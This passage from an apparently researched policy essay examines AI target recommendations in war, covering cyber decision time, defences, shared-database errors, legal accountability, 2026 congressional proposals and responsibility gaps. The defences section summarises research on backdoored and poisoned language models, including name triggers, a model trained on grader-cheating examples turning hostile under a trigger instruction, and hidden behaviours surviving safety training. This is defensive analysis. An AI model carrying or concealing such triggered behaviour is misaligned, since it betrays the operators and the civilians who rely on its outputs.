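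Suppliers can cut off a network by withdrawing their service. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, does not operate in Russia, but Russian units in Ukraine had been using it to receive orders and fly drones. In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected them at Ukraine's request. Hancock (2026) reported in *The Moscow Times* that, according to a senior NATO official, this had left the Russians in a "command and control predicament" and Ukrainian forces had gained ground in the south. NATO supports Ukraine, but Russian pro-war channels also complained of "chaos", according to The Insider.

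The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that the Starlink cut-off had already weakened Russia's long-range attacks on supply routes but was unlikely to stop those nearer the front. The Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales* pointed out that Russia's scattered infantry assaults hardly needed Starlink and that Russia had plenty of drones steered through fibre-optic cable. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink much more heavily, so the same loss would probably have hurt it more. An army that can't target without a remote AI service would be similarly exposed, although this case involved communications rather than AI advice.

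### Less time to judge a cyberattack

An intruder in a computer network can alter a database or shut down a system without a physical attack. Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells intelligence about cyber threats, describes Iranian operators using AI to do research, write malicious code and trick people into handing over access (phishing). AI speeds up each of these tasks, so an attack can go from the first break-in to serious harm faster.

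Leaders need some of that time to find out who is responsible. The time they have left to choose a response is

*time from break-in to harm* − *time to detect it* − *time to identify the attacker*.

Suppose an attack on a power grid takes ten days, defenders notice it after two, and investigators need another five to identify the attacker. The government then has three days to decide what to do before the power goes out. If AI halves the time the attack takes and nothing else changes, the power goes out two days before investigators identify the attacker. These figures are invented, and real ones would require dated logs from both attackers and defenders. AI can also help defenders detect an intrusion sooner, which would recover some of the lost time.

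Attackers may also become harder to identify. Investigators partly rely on an attacker's habits in writing code and messages, which AI can disguise, and Recorded Future lists deniability among the advantages that Iran gains. Even when leaders know who broke in, they may not know why, since spying and sabotage can begin with the same break-in. A government that finds an intruder in its missile-warning network can't immediately tell whether the intruder is reading the data or preparing to disable the network before an attack. If it assumes an attack is coming, it may strike first even though the intruder was only spying.

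A secure line between governments lets one side question the other directly. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used written messages to avoid misunderstandings. Such a line must be separate from the networks under attack, and each side needs to be sure who is at the other end, because impersonation is a risk. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese operation that forged documents and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics.

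*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closest to measuring the benefit of a communication line between leaders. In its games, war broke out less often when the models could communicate. Real leaders may lie to each other or refuse to answer, but keeping a line open is a small burden compared with the harm of a mistaken strike.

### What the defences achieve

Few of the defences have undergone a test that measured how much they help.

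| Defence | Main threat | Measured effect | Known cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having soldiers try to fool the system | Deceived sensors | Exposed the DARPA system's weakness: eight of eight got through | A day, after six days of collecting data |
| Removing names from training data | Poisoning | German answers fell to 0% in all nine versions tested | The researchers knew the trigger |
| Watermarks and records of origin | Fabricated evidence | Exposed individual fakes; no overall rate | Cover only the tools and cameras that add them |
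| Backups in another region | Loss of computing | Most Amazon customers resumed work | Paying for extra storage |
| Portable data centres | Loss of networks | None yet | Up to 1 megawatt of computing each |
| Monitoring after deployment | All | None | Staff time |

The result for removing names is impressive because some of the nine versions had produced over 90 per cent German answers with the names in place. But an army wouldn't know that the trigger was a name. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing or standardising anything that reveals where an example came from, such as a template or a tag, before mixing data from several sources. This would conflict with keeping records of origin, unless the army stored them separately from the text the model learns from.

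Testers who search for a backdoor may not have to guess the trigger exactly. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass a grading script. When 80 per cent of the training data was clean, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 15.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.5 per cent under an ordinary one. Under a similar but new instruction, the rate was 9.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained model. Testers would still have to think of trying a similar instruction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to research in which hidden behaviours survived standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke them.

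Clarke and colleagues also found that a model trained only on poisoned lists looked harmless, so testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can give false reassurance. An army would need to test the system it will actually use, trained on all the data, and test it again whenever a supplier adds more.

Monitoring could catch what those tests miss, but it is slow when the trigger is rare. If a trigger appears in one image in 10,000 and staff check 100 random images a day, they will see it once every 100 days on average. They would do better to focus on cases where the system disagrees with another source. CSET recommends regularly recertifying units that use these tools and recording every flaw and user mistake, as armed forces already do for accidents.

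Portable data centres are part of the Pentagon's response to the strikes in the Gulf. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon plans large national computing centres, smaller regional ones and "data centers in a box" that can work on a ship or a truck without a connection. His testimony includes no test results or price. A disconnected system would stop receiving corrections, so a hospital that opened yesterday might be missing from its map. A commander could allow such a system to count vehicles but not to help approve a building as a target.

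Some of these defences would be worth having even if no enemy tried to deceive a system. For example, a second source that exposes a decoy can also expose an honest misidentification. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

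### Two tools and one database

When two AI tools agree on a target, an officer may feel that she has a second opinion. If both read the same database, they will both repeat its mistakes. Let *d* be the share of records that are wrong, and suppose that any tool that reads a wrong record gives a wrong answer. Let *e* be the chance that a tool makes a mistake of its own when the record is right. The chance that two tools are both wrong is

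*d* + (1 − *d*) × *e*².

If 2 per cent of records are wrong and each tool misreads 5 per cent of the rest, this comes to

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.022,

or about 22 targets in 1,000. Each tool alone is wrong 6.9 per cent of the time, so an officer who assumed that they were independent would multiply 0.069 by 0.069 and expect only about five. A third tool with the same database would reduce the 22 to 20. If the second tool instead used separate records with their own unrelated errors, the true figure really would be about five.

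An enemy who breaks in can make this worse by choosing to corrupt the record that matters, rather than 2 per cent of records at random. Tools that two companies sell under different names may also depend on the same language model or the same satellite.

The Pentagon is nevertheless moving towards a shared source. Stanley describes its War Data Platform as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. An analyst could enter a correction once and have it reach every user, which did not happen with the note about the school in Minab. But a false entry could spread just as fast. An army can share corrections this way and still require a check from outside the database before an attack, such as a new photograph or a call to someone who knows the street.

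Records of origin would help an officer tell whether she has an independent check. If the software traced each tool's answer back to the original observation, she could see that two confident recommendations both came from one photograph taken in 2013. The same test applies to people who check AI advice. A proposed duty would require verification with a source that does not use AI, but an analyst who looked the building up in the same database would add no independent evidence.

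## Who answers in law for a decision taken on AI advice

The law of armed conflict has no separate rules for attacks planned with software. Its duties fall on states and on the people who plan and order attacks, whether their advice comes from a scout, a staff officer or a program. After a mistaken attack, a court or an inquiry would ask what those people knew, what else they could have found out, and whether a reasonable person would have gone ahead.

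Suppose an officer's screen shows a warehouse on the edge of a town, with the label "weapons store, 90% confidence" and an estimate that an attack would kill two civilians. The software does not let her see the images and reports behind either figure. She approves the attack. The warehouse holds no weapons, and the strike kills 30 displaced people sheltering there.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

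The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the three basic duties as binding customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Software can report that lorries visit a warehouse at night, or that its layout matches known weapons stores. A person must then decide whether those facts make the warehouse a military objective at that time. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace this judgement, and that nobody can transfer responsibility for it to a program.

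Software can still influence the judgement. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy gives the example of a system that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability as a threat because its training data did not include people who move as he does. The flag does not legally classify him as a fighter, but an officer who already expects a threat is unlikely to notice the mistake.

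Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate the harm, but a person has to weigh it, because the advantage depends on the commander's plans and there is no common unit for the two. The estimate itself can also mislead. The figure of two deaths assumes that the warehouse really is a weapons store. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a shelter where 30 people would die, the average number of deaths to expect is

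0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8,

more than twice the number on the screen. Many lawyers would treat the chance of a wrong target as a matter of verification, not proportionality, but the officer needs to know about it under either heading.

Verification is part of the duty to take precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. The duty covers both the officer and the planners who put the warehouse on the list, and arguably the commander who gave her a tool that does not show its sources. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so good software can make the duty more demanding. An officer will struggle to justify not checking yesterday's satellite image if a program can fetch it in ten seconds.

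### Whether 90 per cent is enough

The law sets no percentage for how certain an officer must be before approving a target. If the software's confidence figures are accurate and she approves ten targets rated at 90 per cent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else she could have done.

The ICRC thinks that someone who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the law. It wants users to be able to understand the output, compare it with another source, challenge it and disregard it.

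Some lawyers read the duties more permissively. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that even an autonomous weapon could be lawful without a person approving each attack, if those who deployed it could reasonably expect it to follow the rules in that setting. By the same reasoning, an officer could rely on software as she would on a trained observer with a good record. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, commanders are judged by whether they acted in good faith on the information available to them, which could permit such reliance.

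The two readings agree on much of the warehouse case. Warehouses don't move, so if the officer could have obtained a recent image within the hour, she should have asked for it under either reading. If nobody had measured the software's accuracy in towns like this one, even a permissive lawyer would want a better reason to rely on it than the 90 per cent it displayed. The readings diverge if the software has a proven record and rockets are about to leave the building. The permissive lawyer would probably excuse a quick approval, but a lawyer who followed the ICRC would still ask why the army had sent an officer into that situation with a tool that hid its sources.

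### Six routes to accountability

People and states remain responsible for their decisions whether or not they use AI, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains, but responsibility is harder to assign when bad data, a wrong output and poor supervision all contribute. If the attack on the warehouse was unlawful, there are at least six ways to hold somebody responsible for it.

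| Route | What someone must prove | What AI advice makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Individual war crime | An unlawful attack, with intent and knowledge or, before some courts, recklessness | Trust in an approved tool looks like an honest mistake |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and a commander who knew or should have known did not prevent or punish it | There may be no crime by a subordinate, and software is not a subordinate |
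| State responsibility | The state's forces broke an international duty; intent is usually unnecessary | The evidence of which checks were feasible is in classified systems |
| Military discipline | Someone broke an order or neglected a duty | The procedure may have told staff to accept the advice |
| Supplier liability | A defect or false assurance caused the harm, and no immunity applies | The military may have changed the settings or supplied the bad data |
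| Inquiry and compensation | Usually only that the attack harmed civilians | The family may never learn that AI was involved |

A prosecutor would have trouble convicting the officer. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States has not joined the court. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and the UN mission applied a similar standard to the strike on Minab. The prosecutor could argue that the 90 per cent figure was a written warning that one such target in ten would be wrong. The officer's lawyer would reply that her superiors knew this when they approved the tool.

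If she made an honest mistake, her commander had no crime to prevent or punish. The commander's legal position would be worse if staff had been reporting wrong recommendations for months, because the decision to keep using the tool unchanged might then itself be reckless. An army that records its software's errors therefore makes it easier to hold its commanders to account, and this may be one reason some would prefer not to record them.

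State responsibility fits best in theory, because a failure to verify can break the law even if nobody meant harm. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake also counts as a breach. The larger obstacle is finding a court with the power to hear the claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 in 1989, but the two countries agreed on a payment in 1996, which ended the case before any judgment.

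Military discipline can punish carelessness that criminal law does not. After an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people and charged none with a crime. But if a standing instruction told staff to approve any AI recommendation above 85 per cent confidence, an officer who followed it did her duty, and whoever wrote the instruction should answer for the decision.

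Suppliers are well protected from lawsuits, at least in American courts. Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the claims because American law bars such suits over combat in wartime. A separate defence can protect a supplier that built what the government specified and warned it of known dangers. Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), argues that developers' decisions affect outcomes more as systems become more autonomous. The courts have not concluded that developers should therefore pay damages. The Pentagon could still enforce its contract with a supplier, but victims' families are not parties to that contract.

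Compensation often requires the least proof. The American military can make condolence payments without admitting fault, but families have no right to one.

### Crootof's argument about accidents

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has argued for a decade that many accidents in war fall outside all of these routes. Criminal law requires a guilty mind, and state responsibility requires a broken rule. An army that obeys every rule will still kill some civilians by mistake, and the law then obliges nobody to pay compensation. She thinks this gap long predates AI, but that new weapons and software make it more visible. She proposes a system of "war torts", which would require a state to pay compensation for civilian harm even without fault, much as some civilian laws make a company pay for damage from a dangerous activity however careful it was.

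One reply is that existing law already covers careless accidents. If the officer's headquarters could have checked the warehouse and did not, it broke the duty to take precautions and the state owes reparation. This is fair, and it applies to most known failures with AI advice. Crootof herself calls such targeting mistakes preventable in her 2026 article. But the families would still need a court that could hear their claim. Her argument is also still right about accidents that happen when staff make every feasible check and a well-tested tool fails in a way nobody foresaw.

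Other objections concern the remedy. Governments would have to agree to pay for harm that they now regard as lawful, and few have shown any wish to. Payment also would not make anyone explain what happened, so an inquiry would still be necessary. Some commanders might come to think that compensation makes it acceptable to skip a check. But a ministry that had to pay for every misidentified building would have a reason to correct its maps, whoever was at fault. I think that benefit outweighs the danger, provided that payment does not end the inquiry.

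### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each attack. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) cite a congressional researcher's explanation that someone may assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

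Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before operational use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then notify Congress within 30 days and explain why. A program that only recommends targets is not a weapon under the directive, so it needs no waiver and Congress receives no notice. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability even for the weapons it covers.

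On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. CSIS would close that gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of a weapon system. Somebody would then have to decide which software counts as part of the weapon. Without a clear limit, even a program that sorts weather reports might need the approval of three senior officials. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions, since people already cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons"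 means.

A law from the previous year covers advice more directly. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to apply it to every major system by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum performance and defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. A specialised targeting tool with 40 users could therefore go unassessed, although its mistakes might be far more serious than those of a popular tool for writing memos.

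International rules have a similar gap. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers software that generates recommendations, and it calls for documentation that defence staff can audit and for training against automation bias. But it is not legally binding and gives victims no claim.

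Government experts in Geneva have been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, for a review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so one state can block the result. Their working definition covers weapons that can select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A treaty based on that definition would not apply to the warehouse attack, because the officer approved it. The UN General Assembly began a separate discussion of other military uses of AI in 2024. That discussion could eventually cover advice, but so far governments have mainly submitted their views.

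### What Congress proposed in 2026

Several members of Congress tried to close these gaps through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in June. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Covered systems would need fail-safe controls and records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and gives the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

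Senator Mark Kelly's contribution to the defence bill would write the principle of Directive 3000.09 into law. The main reason to do so, according to an academic whom Small Wars Journal consulted, is that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. Kelly still voted against the bill, partly because of its cost.

The committee's text covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, but it concentrates on the moment when force is used. Just Security notes that the Senate bills contain little about earlier steps, such as proposing targets, or about how much time and information a reviewer needs. None systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system affects civilians, and few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a tool. The repository might therefore miss a case like Minab, where the software may only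 have passed on a wrong label.

The House Armed Services Committee's version explicitly mentions advice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. This includes planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change".

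A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, went furthest on checking AI advice. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reported that Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced it in July. For five years, the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, except in missile defence. It would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. The word "or" weakens this requirement considerably, because oversight alone would satisfy it and can mean only watching a screen.

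The verification duty is a good idea but needs tighter wording, because a clerk could comply by looking up the warehouse in the same register that gave the software the wrong information. The bill should require a recent source that does not depend on the data behind the recommendation.

| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon, with waivers | No, only functions in weapon systems |
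| Political Declaration (2023) | None | Yes, in general terms |
| Geneva draft on autonomous weapons | None | No |
| Senate committee text | Would be law | Partly, through AI used in targeting |
| House committee text | Would require a revised directive | Yes |
| July House bill | Would be law | Yes, for AI-generated targets |

In July, Just Security compared the two chambers' defence bills and mentioned no duty in either to verify targets with a non-AI source. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the text the two chambers negotiated, since it comes with a joint explanatory statement. It was still a bill on that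 date, so none of these proposals had become law through it. If the enacted version drops the House committee's wording on systems that "recommend", the Pentagon could keep leaving targeting advice out of Directive 3000.09.

### Objections about speed and cost

The Pentagon's leaders object to rules that slow them down. Hegseth's January strategy said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, takes a more moderate view. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen its restrictions as the technology improved. The five-year limit in the July bill partly addresses that concern.

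The work needed to check a target without AI varies. If each check takes 20 minutes, checking the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would take 333 hours, or 28 people each working a twelve-hour shift. That is a modest staff for a campaign in which a single Tomahawk costs about two million dollars. Checking would be harder if it required fresh drone footage of each site, because aircraft are scarcer than analysts.

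The objection is stronger for a lorry that will drive away in five minutes. A 20-minute check would let it escape, and its rockets might kill people elsewhere. For such cases, a law could allow a shorter check against whatever independent source is available, and require the commander to record why there was no time for more. This exception would not need to cover buildings that planners have kept on file for years.

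Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work. If software replaces most of them, a separate check would use up some of the savings and partly replace the checking that the army's ordinary staff used to do.

### The records an inquiry would need

All six routes depend on finding out what happened, yet the Senate bills give little guidance on what the Pentagon must keep. A requirement to record the "logic" behind a target is difficult to meet with a language model, because an explanation that it writes afterwards may not describe how it produced its answer. An inquiry into the warehouse would need a record of what the software received and displayed at the time:

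- the images, reports and database entries that the software used, with their dates and as they stood that day;
- the version of the software, its settings and its standing instructions;
- the exact recommendation and screen that the officer saw, including any warnings and alternatives;
- the times at which she opened the file, asked for more information and approved the attack;
- any independent check, with the name of the person who made it and the source;
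- the results of the strike, including later reports of civilian deaths.

Investigators need the saved output because a language model may produce a different output if they run the query again. It is just as important to keep the database entries as they stood at the time of the strike, since somebody may correct them later.

These records could move the blame from one person to another. If the log shows that the images were one click away and the officer approved after eight seconds, she has a case to answer. If it shows that the tool provided no images and that she had asked for them twice, the inquiry should examine the people who bought the tool and the commander who refused her request. Error reports from earlier months would show whether that commander had been warned.

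Logs can show that an officer opened an image but not that she looked at it carefully, and staff who know this may open every file for two seconds to protect themselves. An inquiry also needs files on the targets that reviewers rejected. Without them, it cannot tell whether an eight-second approval was normal or whether reviewers ever refused a recommendation.

The military has enough storage to keep a file on each target. At an assumed 50 megabytes per file, records for the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop with a large drive. Long videos would need much more space, but the military already stores huge amounts of drone footage. Secrecy is a stronger objection than storage, because the files would reveal how the military finds its targets. An inspector with security clearance, outside the chain of command, could hold copies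 and publish findings without the sensitive details.

The Pentagon can already trace some of its use of AI when it has a reason to. Just Security reports on a June 2026 filing in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. In it, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that a government version of the Grok chatbot had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Yet the military could not say whether Maven had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

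## Whether AI advice can leave no one morally responsible

Even an inquiry with perfect records might find that nobody broke a rule. In the invented strike at Ostrel, the software might have left a mapped clinic out of its summary for reasons nobody could have foreseen. A court would probably acquit everyone involved, including the officer who approved the attack. An acquittal would not settle whether anybody deserves moral blame, since the law leaves some wrongs unpunished and sometimes holds people liable even when they were careful. Some philosophers think that nobody would deserve blame in such a case, and that this is a reason not to use certain machines in war at all.

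### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary objects. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because nobody expects candles to do that. Instructions, whether written or understood, transfer control from the maker to the user, and responsibility along with it. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

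Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. Its programmers, he argues, are like the parents of grown-up children and cannot answer for everything it does. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Together, the two papers give this argument:

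1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could have known, the facts that mattered.
2. Some machines cause deaths that nobody could control or foresee in this way.
3. So nobody is morally responsible for those deaths.
4. It is wrong to fight by a means that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.
5. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

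Matthias argues only for the first three steps. Sparrow defends the fourth by arguing that an army owes even its enemies someone who accepts responsibility for killing them, and otherwise treats them "like vermin". He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. The word "typically" is needed because blameless accidents happen in every war, and Sparrow does not think they make a weapon immoral.

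### The same argument for advice

Sparrow's future robots have something like beliefs and values of their own. A program that labels warehouses has neither. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, where an officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Advice software therefore does not create a gap by choosing its own targets, but it might create one by leaving people ignorant. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong. For advice, the argument becomes:

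1. An officer is responsible for a wrongful death only if she controlled the decision and could have known what made it wrong.
2. An officer who relies on advice she cannot check sometimes could not have known.
3. Nobody who built, bought or authorised the system could have foreseen the error either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the deaths that follow from AI advice.

The first premise is right only if it allows for earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, an officer may be responsible for her ignorance today if she ignored a warning about the software last month.

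The second premise is true less often than it seems, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he says, nobody would need the program. This is a serious challenge to human review, because a reviewer must be able to judge the result to add anything, yet one who could do all the work would make the software unnecessary. But an analyst who could never search 10,000 images can still look carefully at the one the software flagged. The premise holds mainly when the advice draws on more data than anyone could read, or when the reviewer has no time.

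The third premise rests on a confusion between foreseeing a particular error and foreseeing that there will be errors. Suppose tests show that 2 per cent of a tool's recommendations are wrong. The commander who adopts the tool cannot know which recommendations will be wrong, but she can be practically certain that some of the next 1,000 will be. She can be responsible for accepting this known risk even though the statistics do not guarantee that the tool will be right in a given case, which is Matthias's reason for dismissing them.

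She may still have been right to accept it, if every alternative was worse. In that case she owes an explanation but does not deserve resentment. Matthias treats these as two separate meanings of responsibility. Following advice can therefore lead to a death for which nobody deserves blame, but someone can still be required to explain it, unless the army has failed to decide who.

### Who else might be responsible

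A commander who chooses to rely on the software can answer for that choice. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines because simpler ones cannot handle the same tasks. That may be true of lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but armies selected targets for centuries without such software. Sparrow objects that it is odd to treat a "smart" system like a stray shell. The more a machine decides, he argues, the less fair it is to punish a commander for what it does. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. But the comparison supports holding commanders responsible. If a commander sent children to fight, most people would blame him for much of what followed, because he gave lethal choices to those who could not answer for them.

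This reply does not apply to the officer who had to use a tool that others chose. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A defence minister could sign such a promise for advice tools. Victims' relatives would then have someone to question, and the minister would have a reason to ask hard questions before signing. But a promise to bear the consequences cannot make someone blameworthy for an error that nobody could have prevented. It provides accountability more than moral responsibility, though that may be enough for a family that wants an answer.

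Developers and buyers may also be at fault. Ringquist and Thompson adapt the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In their version, a model picks the track, and they argue that the model's designer is still responsible for who dies. Drinkall reaches a similar conclusion about buyers from his simulated air wars. Some models struck civilian targets more often than others, so choosing a model also means choosing which legal and moral risks to accept. A ministry that has seen such results cannot claim that the risk was unforeseeable, and one that never looked for them was negligent.

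However, negligence covers only carelessness. Sparrow thinks that if the developers tested the system properly and disclosed its limits, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle. Matthias argues that some systems learn by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of how they work rather than a flaw that a better engineer would have removed. A ministry can reduce this problem by preventing a targeting tool from learning while in use, so that officers rely on the same version that was tested. Even then, tests cannot reveal everything the tool has failed to learn.

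An army might instead be responsible as a body. It bought the software, set the pace of work and kept the map, and perhaps no single member was involved in all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible when something goes wrong. Blaming the institution avoids having to find one culprit among dozens of people who each contributed a little. Unlike a machine, an army consists of people who can explain what happened, apologise, pay compensation and change the procedure. That is a reply to sceptics who say that calling an army responsible may be a polite way of excusing everyone, since an army cannot feel guilt or go to prison. But each member may think of "the institution" as somebody else, so one named person must answer on its behalf.

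Others deny that the problem is new. A scout may honestly mistake a wedding for a gathering of fighters, and his commander cannot directly inspect his thinking. Matthias himself remarks that examinations and psychological tests exist because people cannot directly observe what others know. He also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that even fully autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

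The best answer to this is that AI could make deaths that are no one's fault much more common. A scout who lied or never looked is to blame, but software never is. A faulty update can also reach every headquarters that installs it, affecting more decisions than one scout's mistake would. Such deaths could then change from rare accidents into a normal result of how an army fights, which is what Sparrow condemns in his fourth premise.

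### Tracking reasons and tracing to a person

If the problem is a lack of control, one solution is to say what adequate control requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions, adapted from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knowingly chose a random method.

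Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the facts and human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose soldiers use a system to find out whether children are present at a target. It must report children if and only if they are there, and what happens next must change accordingly. A system that gives correct answers can still fail this condition, because it may be right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it classified as a wolf.

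The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her accountable for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a tool's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the tool. Neither the programmers nor the commander understand both things, so the condition is not met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

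Having a person in the loop does not by itself satisfy either condition. A system could meet both without a person approving each attack, if people who understood it had limited it to suitable situations. An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has control in this sense, and is guilty because of that control.

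The theory leaves open whose reasons a system should track. A commander's reason to strike before noon may conflict with a lawyer's reason to wait. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

### An officer with ten seconds

In a hypothetical case, an officer receives one recommendation at a time, with a label, a score and a small image. She has ten seconds to approve or refuse each one, and no power to delay a decision while someone checks. One morning the system recommends a building that a clinic has recently moved into.

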